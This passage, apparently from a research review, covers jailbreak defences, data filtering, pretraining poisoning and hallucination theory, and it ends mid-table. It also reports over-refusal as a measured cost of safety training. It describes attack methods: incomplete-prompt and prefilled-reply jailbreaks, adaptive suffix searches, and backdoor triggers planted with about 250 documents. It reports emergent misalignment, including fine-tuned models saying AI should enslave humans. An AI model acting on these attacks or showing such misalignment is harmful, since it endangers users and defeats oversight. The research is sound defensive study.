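Developers can also respond to a new kind of failure by adding examples of it to safety training, and the results can help show what caused it. If missing coverage caused the failure, adding the missing form of request should help, and models trained on many forms should handle new ones better. If competing objectives caused it, adding new forms may help little, and strengthening refusal might work even without them.

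These experiments need to test the model on harmless requests too, because a model that refuses nearly everything will resist jailbreaks, whatever caused the original failures. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal and usually measure it with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

### Variety in a guard model's training data

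Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data helps guard models catch failures they weren't trained on. Their benchmark, MOOD, keeps seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They put one kind back at a time and measured recall on the others. With Gemma 2 9B, adding examples of secret tool use raised recall on lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Both failures involve tools, so the gain may come from their similarity. Adding jailbreaks raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 57.5%, which is harder to explain by similarity.

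To separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of its similarity to the failure being tested, the researchers used the same data in two ways. When the tested failure is scheming, for example, the "union" version uses six guard models, each trained on the basic data plus one of the six other kinds of failure. A scheming conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it. The "all-but-one" version uses a single guard model trained on the basic data plus all six other kinds. Both versions benefit if one of those kinds resembles scheming, so if the all-but-one model still catches more, it must have learned something from the combination that it could not have learned from any single kind.

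The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B on each kind of failure when the training data left that kind out.

| | Basic training only | Union of six models | All-but-one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
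| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The all-but-one model did much better than the union on scheming and secret tool use. On the other five kinds of failure, the two were close or the union did better. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unseen failures but that developers should not rely on it.

The comparison somewhat favours the union over variety, though. Each of the union's six models may flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model flags only 1%. A looser threshold catches more failures without any new training: letting the original guard model flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raised its published average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%.

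The all-but-one models caught more of every kind of failure than the basic guard model did. Their average recall across the seven kinds was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the basic guard model alone and 39.2% for the basic guard model with both OOD detectors. The gains were less consistent for the other five base models. With Gemma 2 27B, for example, recall on jailbreaks stayed at about 49%, and recall on controlling replies fell from 84.7% to 81.5%. No all-but-one model caught more than about 10% of the insecure code.

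These results support the view that guard models miss failures partly because their training doesn't cover them. They don't test whether competing objectives cause failures, because a guard model never has to choose between helping a user and refusing.

### Training on unfinished requests

There is some evidence that coverage matters for assistants too. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on safety data built from their multi-turn attack and reported that the models became more robust but somewhat less useful. The coverage explanation predicts this gain in robustness when developers add a form of request to training.

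Kim, Park and Choi had less success in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. They examined harmful requests that break off mid-sentence, which can lead the model to finish the sentence. On average across their tests, 38% of the unfinished requests produced some harmful content, compared with 26% of the same requests written as complete questions. These figures count any harm score above zero. When only scores above the middle of the scale were counted, the rates were 25% and 14%. Models often refused only after completing the harmful sentence.

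The size of the effect depends on the prompt format. The main experiments left out the usual markers around the user's turn. When the markers were included, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to unfinished requests only slightly more often than to complete ones (18.2% versus 16.7%), but the gap remained large for Qwen3 4B (65.5% versus 42.4%).

Kim and colleagues then trained the Llama model to refuse immediately, using 1,000 unfinished harmful requests with three kinds of ending. Harmful answers became much less common for only one of the three. Among the kinds left out of training, one clearly improved, while most of the others changed little or got worse. Similar training made Qwen3 4B give more harmful answers. The researchers suspect that blunt refusals conflicted with Qwen's tendency to reinterpret harmful requests as safe ones.

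The poor transfer to new endings is consistent with missing coverage, since the model seems to have learned particular phrases. However, the coverage explanation also predicts improvement on all three kinds of ending in the training data, and two barely improved. Kim and colleagues suggest that a distinctive phrase is easy to learn as a warning sign, while common phrases occur too often in harmless text to be useful as one.

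Competing objectives may explain more of the result. Refusing mid-sentence conflicts with what a model learned in pretraining about how sentences continue. In line with this, the training helped more with complete questions than with the unfinished requests it was designed for. The researchers also found units in the models whose activity tracks the end of a sentence. Moderately amplifying these units led to more immediate refusals without any new safety examples, but amplifying them too much made the models produce irrelevant text.

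### Fifteen plain requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) found that training on plain harmful requests also helps against disguised ones, though it should do little if missing coverage is the main cause of jailbreaks. The method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to turn up or down the output of some of its attention heads, the components that let the model draw on earlier tokens. The main comparison used only 15 harmful requests paired with refusals in the model's own style, and 15 harmless requests paired with the model's usual answers.

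The researchers kept the number of examples fixed and changed only the kind of harmful request. They tested five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 new harmful prompts. The table shows averages over the five models, and its last column comes from 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Harmful requests in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary harmless requests answered | Alarming but harmless requests refused |
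|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| 15 hand-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| 15 with optimised suffixes | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on the mixture and caused little over-refusal. The original models already rejected about 90% of plain requests, so this training did not introduce a type of request they were unable to refuse. The models must already have been able to tell most of the disguised requests from harmless ones, and the training probably made them act on that difference more reliably. This fits the evidence from inside models that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without removing the internal signal that a request is harmful.

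Two of the models rejected fewer new hand-written jailbreaks after training on the mixture, which included hand-written jailbreaks, than after training on plain requests alone. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broader coverage helped. DeepSeek 7B rejected 73% after training on the mixture and 93% after plain requests, and OpenChat 3.5 rejected 74% and 85%. The mixture contained only five hand-written jailbreaks, so this may be an accident of a tiny training set. Coverage does seem to have helped somewhat when all 15 examples were hand-written jailbreaks, with an overall failure rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.6% for plain requests.

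The experiment used nine types of test prompt. Six come from automated searches for text that makes a model comply, and the other three are plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and requests that another language model rewrites repeatedly. None is devoted to ciphers, low-resource languages or conversations over several turns. The result is therefore strong evidence about optimised text but much weaker evidence about the inputs for which mismatched generalisation is most plausible.

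Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Obidov and colleagues tested the version trained on plain requests by running a suffix search and repeated rewriting directly against the defended models. These models rejected an average of 85.2% of the adaptive attacks, compared with 59.2% for the original models. The defended models had rejected 94.7% of the non-adaptive versions, so adapting the attacks nearly tripled the failure rate, from 5.3% to 14.8%. The adaptive suffix search still succeeded 28.5% of the time on DeepSeek.

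### Answering both versions of a request in the same way

Consistency training pairs a plain harmful request with the same request disguised by added text, such as a role-play scenario. The model learns to respond to the disguised version as it would to the plain one. Its own reply to the plain request serves as the example, so nobody has to write refusals for it to learn from.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of the method. One trains the model to give the same reply to a plain request and a disguised version of it, and the other trains it to have similar activations while reading them. For each model, they kept only the 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model had refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The first two columns below give the share of harmful prompts in two test sets that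 got an unsafe answer, and the last two give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered.

| | Unsafe, ClearHarm | Unsafe, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| – trained for the same replies | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| – trained for similar activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
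| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| – trained for the same replies | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| – trained for similar activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Irpan and colleagues trained a model to reply to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, which cut the rate of unsafe answers from 67.8% to 2.9%. It is hard to tell why the training worked. It adds disguised requests to the training data and also teaches the model to disregard any text that pulls against refusal, so an improvement would be expected whether the failures came from missing coverage or competing objectives. The researchers tested on a mixture of jailbreaks used in training and new ones but did not report the two groups separately, so the result does not measure transfer to new attacks.

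A newer version of the method gives better evidence about the cause. In the 2025 version, the model writes its reply to the plain request once, before training, and then learns to copy it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) instead has the model answer the disguised request afresh at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then assesses every token of that answer. The score for a token is

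ln P(token | disguised request, reply so far) − ln P₀(token | plain request, reply so far)

where P is the probability from the model in training and P₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. Suppose the model gives an agreeable first word a probability of 0.6 after the disguised request, and the frozen copy gives it 0.003 after the plain one. The score is ln 200, or about 5.3. If the probabilities for the first word of a refusal are 0.2 and 0.9, the score is about −1.5. Training lowers the average score, so agreeable openings become less likely and refusals more likely.

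The researchers trained three open models with 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested the models on 100 different requests. The original models gave unsafe answers to 32% to 38% of the disguised test requests. The new method reduced this to 0% or 1%, and the older method reduced it to between 0% and 4%.

The two methods differed more when the attacker could adapt. The researchers trained a separate language model, by trial and error, to jailbreak each defended model. It succeeded on 97% of the test requests against the original models. Against the older method, it succeeded on about 12% with Qwen3 4B and 4% with Qwen3 8B, and against the new method on 0% and 1%. (The paper's abstract gives a lower defence rate for the older method, 87% on average, than these results imply.)

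Both methods used the same pairs of prompts, so they covered the same forms of request. The gap between 12% and 0% on Qwen3 4B must therefore come from how the model learned from those prompts. Coverage may still matter, because the training jailbreaks were rewritten requests, much like the attacks in the test. The experiment shows transfer to new harmful subjects and to a more persistent attacker, but it did not include a different family of attack, such as ciphers.

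### Using safety knowledge without a reminder

Models can also have learned that something is dangerous and still fail to mention it. The same 2026 paper tested this with SAGE-Eval, a benchmark built on 104 safety facts from official and other authoritative sources. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes, a choking hazard, for a 20-month-old. The question is not adversarial and looks ordinary.

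During training, the frozen copy received a guideline containing the relevant fact, while the model being trained received only the question. The model thus learned to answer as if it had the guideline. The test questions came from different safety domains than the training questions, so training could not have supplied the facts needed to answer them. On these questions, the method did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and about as well for the third.

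Any improvement on the new domains must draw on facts the model had already learned, so part of the original problem was that the model did not apply what it knew. Covering more hazards is not the only remedy for that. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with agents, where examples of good behaviour helped much more when the replies discussed the model's values. In both cases, the content of the example replies mattered as well as the range of situations they covered.

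The model may still learn the wrong habit. The guideline about tomatoes required the frozen copy to answer helpfully, include the warning and not refuse, but the trained model warned of the choking hazard and declined to give a recipe with whole tomatoes. On a companion set of harmless questions, training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1, while the other two models stayed at or above their original scores.

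### The cost in refused harmless requests

Some high defence rates come from models that fail to answer most harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of their five models on the same 30 examples. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch, but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests. A researcher who looked only at the attack results could mistake the high rejection rate for excellent transfer to unseen jailbreaks.

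The older form of consistency training had a similar effect on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The training stopped nearly all the adaptive attacks, but the model refused many more harmless requests, and its accuracy fell below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The newer form preserved much more of the model's ability, so the two Qwen models give a better comparison between the methods.

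After training for the same replies, the share of harmless prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell by about 12 percentage points on XSTest, whose questions merely sound dangerous, and by 25 points on the WildJailbreak set, whose harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks. The training pairs included disguised harmful requests but no disguised harmless ones, so the model probably learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse.

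Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, which is standard practice, would reduce the over-refusal, but they did not test this. Some of their other training settings caused less over-refusal but improved safety less. The two harmless test sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, and every prompt was chosen because it looks harmful, so most users would meet far fewer unnecessary refusals than these figures suggest.

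## Would cleaner training data prevent unsafe outputs?

Refusal training and consistency training both act on a model that can already write harmful text. According to the data-quality explanation, unsafe outputs originate in pretraining, when the model acquires that ability. The web text in a pretraining corpus includes abuse, fraud and instructions for violence, and the model learns to imitate all of it. On this view, a jailbreak only elicits what the model has already learned, however strange or ordinary the input looks, and a model that had never been trained on such text could not produce it.

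There is good evidence that harmful text in the corpus makes a pretrained model's output more harmful. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found toxicity in web text that probably enables models to write abuse even when the prompt is innocuous. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the link by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. When 4chan made up 10% of the data, the toxicity of the model's output rose from 41 to 50 on a 100-point scale in one test and from 31 to 46 in another.

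The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and sensitive personal data from a model's pretraining corpus, then adding separate safety training. Filters for individual harms were still planned. Filtering changes what the data covers as well as its quality, because removing all text about poisoning also removes the warnings about it.

### Unsafe answers from safe data

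*Beyond Safe Data* tested filtering in an invented medical world, where the researchers could define harm exactly and control everything the models read. The world has 10,000 compounds and 1,500 health outcomes, some of them dangerous. A forward statement gives a compound's effect, such as heart failure. A reverse statement starts from an outcome and names a compound that causes it. Only reverse statements about dangerous outcomes count as harmful, because they tell the reader how to hurt someone, whereas a forward statement may be a useful warning about a side effect.

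The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text, then taught each one to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. The table shows how often they gave the harmful answer under two attacks. One attack supplies the start of the reply, and the other trains the model further on harmless examples.

| Pretraining text | Start of reply supplied | Further harmless training |
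|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten to stress the danger | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about dangerous outcomes removed | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

After ordinary filtering, no pretraining document named a compound as a way to cause a dangerous outcome, but the model could still name one. Its training data included statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", and it had learned to work back from harmless outcomes, such as lower blood pressure, to the compounds that cause them. Applying that skill to the fact about drug B produces the harmful answer. The invented world makes this inference unusually easy, because each fact appears in over a thousand wordings and reversing it takes a single step. But real corpora also contain many facts that are harmless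 separately and dangerous together.

Removing everything about dangerous outcomes from the training data prevented the unsafe answers, but general performance fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that fall may have occurred because the test included questions about dangerous side effects, which the stricter filter had removed. If those questions made up a third of the test, failing all of them would cut a score of 73.5% to about 49%. The result is therefore weak evidence that strict filtering damages a model's other abilities. Losing those facts is still a drawback, because patients need to know about side effects.

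The safety reflections are short labels inserted at regular intervals in the pretraining text. Each marks whether the preceding passage is safe, and the text ends after an unsafe passage, which teaches the model to stop. This version kept the same medical facts as ordinary filtering and scored 75.0% on general performance. The harmful answer was just as easy to work out, so the improvement must come from what the model learned to do with that answer. The labels had to be in the pretraining text. When the researchers added them only in later training, the attack that supplies the start of the reply succeeded up to 44.2% of the time.

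*Beyond Safe Data* also tested reflections on real text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and an educational web corpus that its makers had already filtered for quality and safety. With ordinary safety training, models trained on this corpus still gave unsafe answers 64.2% of the time when given the start of the reply. Adding reflections to both pretraining and later training cut this to 7.5%. Adding them only to later training cut it to 17.7%, and adding them only to pretraining did not help (65.5%). Against optimised suffixes, reflections in both stages reduced unsafe answers from 21.2% to 2.9% on one set of requests and from 35.7% to 1.6% on another.

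These gains are consistent with coverage being important. The labels gave the model examples of safe and unsafe text from a much wider range of contexts than safety training does, and the model became better at recognising unsafe replies. The protection also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When an attacker could fine-tune it on harmful examples without the developer's countermeasures, 79.5% of harmful requests succeeded.

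### Knowledge that filtering can remove

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got much better results from filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They measured the effect with biology questions that are related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves.

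When the model had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This strongly supports the data explanation for specialised knowledge, because these models had no suppressed ability for an attacker to recover.

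This appears to conflict with the medical experiment because the two filters removed different things. Ordinary filtering in the invented world left facts from which the model could work out what was missing. The blocklist, like the stricter medical filter, removed nearly the whole subject, and little was lost by doing so because the subject was a small part of the corpus. Filtering may also be more effective in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones.

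However, filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't teach a model to refuse. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it successfully, as a model with a search tool might. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous subjects prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The experiment tested only whether the models had harmful knowledge, not whether they would agree to share it, because the researchers did not turn them into chat assistants.

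### Why removing toxic text may not help

O'Brien and colleagues contrast their result with two studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes worse at resisting hostile inputs. The second study, *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. Every model then received the same kind of safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

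| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus less safe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. The largest improvements came from adding text that discussed harmful subjects responsibly, so the way the corpus discussed harm mattered more than how much it did so. Rewriting helped here but worked poorly in the medical experiment, perhaps because the rewritten medical statements still linked each outcome to its cause.

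These figures measure how well safety training survives later changes to the model, not how well the model resists hostile inputs. All the models complied with almost no harmful requests immediately after safety training, and they differed only after further training on mathematics. *Beyond Safe Data* tested Maini and colleagues' finished model with supplied openings and optimised suffixes, and found that both could easily bypass its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

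Li and colleagues attacked two models with hostile inputs found by an automated suffix search. The attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the model trained on clean data and 82% for the model trained with 10% toxic data. With activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes, the rates fell to 46% for the clean-data model and 38.5% for the toxic-data model. The gap of 15 requests out of 200 could easily be chance. It gives little reason to think that toxic data make a model more robust, but training on clean data clearly did not protect the model from this attack.

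The evidence on toxicity itself is stronger. With weak steering, the toxicity score on one test was 36 for the model trained on clean data and 16 for the model whose training data included 4chan. With preference training and no steering, the scores were 39 and 27. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with less damage to the model's other capabilities. The benefit of steering began to shrink once more than 10% of the training data was toxic.

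O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering removes dangerous knowledge but not harmful behaviour. Insulting somebody or agreeing to a bad request requires no precise facts, so a model can pick up such behaviour from almost any large body of text. It may then need to have seen the behaviour to learn to avoid it. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily reconstruct it. The researchers present this explanation as speculation, but it accounts for most of the results, apart from those of the medical experiment.

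The timing of safety data in pretraining may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a benefit from introducing the data at the start or a fifth of the way through.

### When bad data cause unsafe replies to ordinary questions

In some experiments, bad training data clearly caused unsafe outputs without anyone attacking the model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, some of which said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers.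 With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

Models fine-tuned on secure answers to coding requests did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models also stayed well behaved on the open questions when the training answers were insecure but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. These controls make it fairly clear that insecure code caused misalignment only when the assistant appeared to be harming an unsuspecting user. The open questions were as different from the secure code as from the insecure code, so that difference alone does not explain the misalignment.

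This failure differs from a jailbreak. The models trained on insecure code still mostly refused explicit harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not become broadly malicious. So bad data can cause unsafe output without weakening the refusals that most safety tests measure.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it anything new. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The pretrained version and the version fine-tuned on insecure code both gave a published harmful reply a much higher probability than the ordinary chat version did. If this account is right, the harmful behaviour came from pretraining and the insecure code uncovered it.

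Erosion of safety training cannot easily explain Betley and colleagues' results from fine-tuning the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training to lose. It gave many misaligned answers after training on insecure code and few after training on secure code. The comparison is flawed because this model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and malicious answers are hard to tell apart. Both accounts may be partly right, and in both, the bad examples cause the misalignment.

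Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data are not bad. *DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples from ordinary instruction datasets. One dataset made Qwen2.5 much less safe but caused no obvious change in Llama 3. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples reduced the damage, though some models remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

Developers also cannot always recognise bad data by reading it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and then generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences, which a filter for harmful content would not flag, could still make another model misaligned.

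### Planted triggers and other joint causes

Bad data can also create a weakness that only certain inputs reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless chats, as would probably happen if bad examples entered a real training set. The models seemed safe on the usual open questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

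The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a code template. For models trained on only 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. Further training on 10,000 harmless chats did not remove the problem. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

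These inputs cause failures because they resemble the bad training data. This is almost the reverse of the out-of-distribution explanation, although both could be true of the same input. It also complicates Betley and colleagues' control. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching also became misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues told it that a task was for educational purposes.

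An attacker can create such a weakness by planting documents that pair a trigger phrase with bad behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

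Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, which can help someone do harm in a way that gibberish can't. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which it complied if the trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. The unsafe answers required both the planted examples and the trigger. Without the trigger the model still refused, so a standard safety test would not detect the problem.

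The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted that many in the training corpora of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The attack never succeeded after post-training in the five runs it lists with 250 documents. The behaviour may have been harder to plant, or later training may have removed it. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their triggers. The newer study ran each setting only once, so the number of documents needed for a lasting trigger remains uncertain.

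### What each intervention tests

These experiments change different parts of the process, so they test different causes. Several change data quality and data coverage together.

| Intervention | What it changes | Cause it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing explicit harmful statements | Harmful examples, while related facts remain | Data quality |
| Removing a whole subject | Harmful examples and nearly all related knowledge | Data quality and coverage together |
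| Adding rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons | How the corpus treats harmful subjects | Missing examples of how to respond to harm |
| Adding safety reflections | The model's practice in judging text and stopping | Missing safety behaviour |
| Adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text | Exposure to toxicity | Data quality, and whether later training can correct it |
| Fine-tuning on insecure instead of secure code | The quality of the example answers | Data quality |
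| Giving a harmless reason for the insecure code | The assistant's apparent intent in the examples | What the model learns from bad examples |
| Asking the same questions in a coding format | The input, with the model held fixed | An input that activates a weakness from bad data |
| Planting documents, then adding or omitting the trigger | The training data and the input | Bad data and a particular input as a joint cause |

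## How do the causes of hallucination differ from those of unsafe output?

Harmful text in a corpus makes a model's output more harmful, but the best-developed theory of hallucination predicts false statements even when the training data contain no errors, the questions are familiar and nobody is attacking the model. Some researchers argue instead that the two failures have the same causes.

### False statements from true data

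In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, instructing it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers explain such errors by comparing writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard as judging, because if a model reliably wrote true birthdays, its probabilities could be used to pick the true ones out of a list. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

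To make this exact, they turn the language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The classifier labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and wrong otherwise. Its test is half valid responses from the training text and half wrong responses picked at random. If the classifier mislabels a share m of the test, then the share of the model's own responses that are wrong is at least

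2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to responses above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

The bound comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. Each wrong response it accepts has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so if it accepts many of them, the model must often write them. The valid responses it rejects fall below the threshold, where a calibrated model puts as much total probability as the training text does. Valid responses can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to wrong ones.

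Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are wrong. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier labels every date as wrong. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly how often a random guess would be wrong.

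The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know". But if the training text always gives a date, the model would then put all its probability on a response that the text never contains. δ would be 1, and the bound would not guarantee any errors. Pretraining discourages this because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text, which keeps δ small. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as unavoidable only for well-calibrated pretrained models. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

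A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts a corpus lacks. It uses the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays it gives only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source should concern people whose birthdays are missing. A calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20% of all these further questions wrong. The errors need not fall on the birthdays seen once, which the model may have memorised.

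The exact result has correction terms. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the error rate on birthdays is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and N is 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With one million examples, it falls to about 7.7% minus δ, so the simple rule holds only for very large datasets.

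This argument does not depend on out-of-distribution inputs. In the theorem, the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and a question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as one about Einstein's. The training data do have a gap, but unlike the gap in mismatched generalisation, it is only a missing answer, since the model has seen many questions of this form. More examples about other people would not help, because one person's birthday does not predict another's.

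Kalai and colleagues list several other factors, including model quality, distribution shift and false training data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute most of this difference to model quality, assuming the two models had similar training data. Their example of distribution shift is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training data. Models can also copy common misconceptions from false training data. Real corpora should therefore produce more errors than the bound implies, since it assumes that the data are entirely true.

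### Why guessing survives later training

The bound applies to pretrained models, and developers could in principle teach a model to admit uncertainty after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

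"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should say "I don't know". A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average. The paper proposes changing the main benchmarks this way, because adding a few hallucination tests would do little to offset all the tests that reward guessing.

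Hallucination resembles failures caused by competing objectives, since in both cases training favours an answer over a non-answer. But safety training rewards some refusals, so a jailbreak has to overcome a trained tendency to refuse. Right-or-wrong grading never rewards "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing.

Guessing raises a model's expected score as a matter of arithmetic, but how much hallucination this explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules, and a company that judges its models by such benchmarks may still train them with other rewards. Grading also cannot explain a miscounted letter if nothing in the model signalled uncertainty.

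### Hallucinations as adversarial examples

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, propose that hallucination "may be another view of adversarial examples". They collected common-sense questions that models normally answered correctly and wrote a false answer to each. They then ran a gradient-based search, similar to the suffix searches described earlier, for a prompt that would make the model give that false answer. The search started either from the original question, replacing only some of its tokens, or from 20 random tokens.

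| Starting point of the search | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
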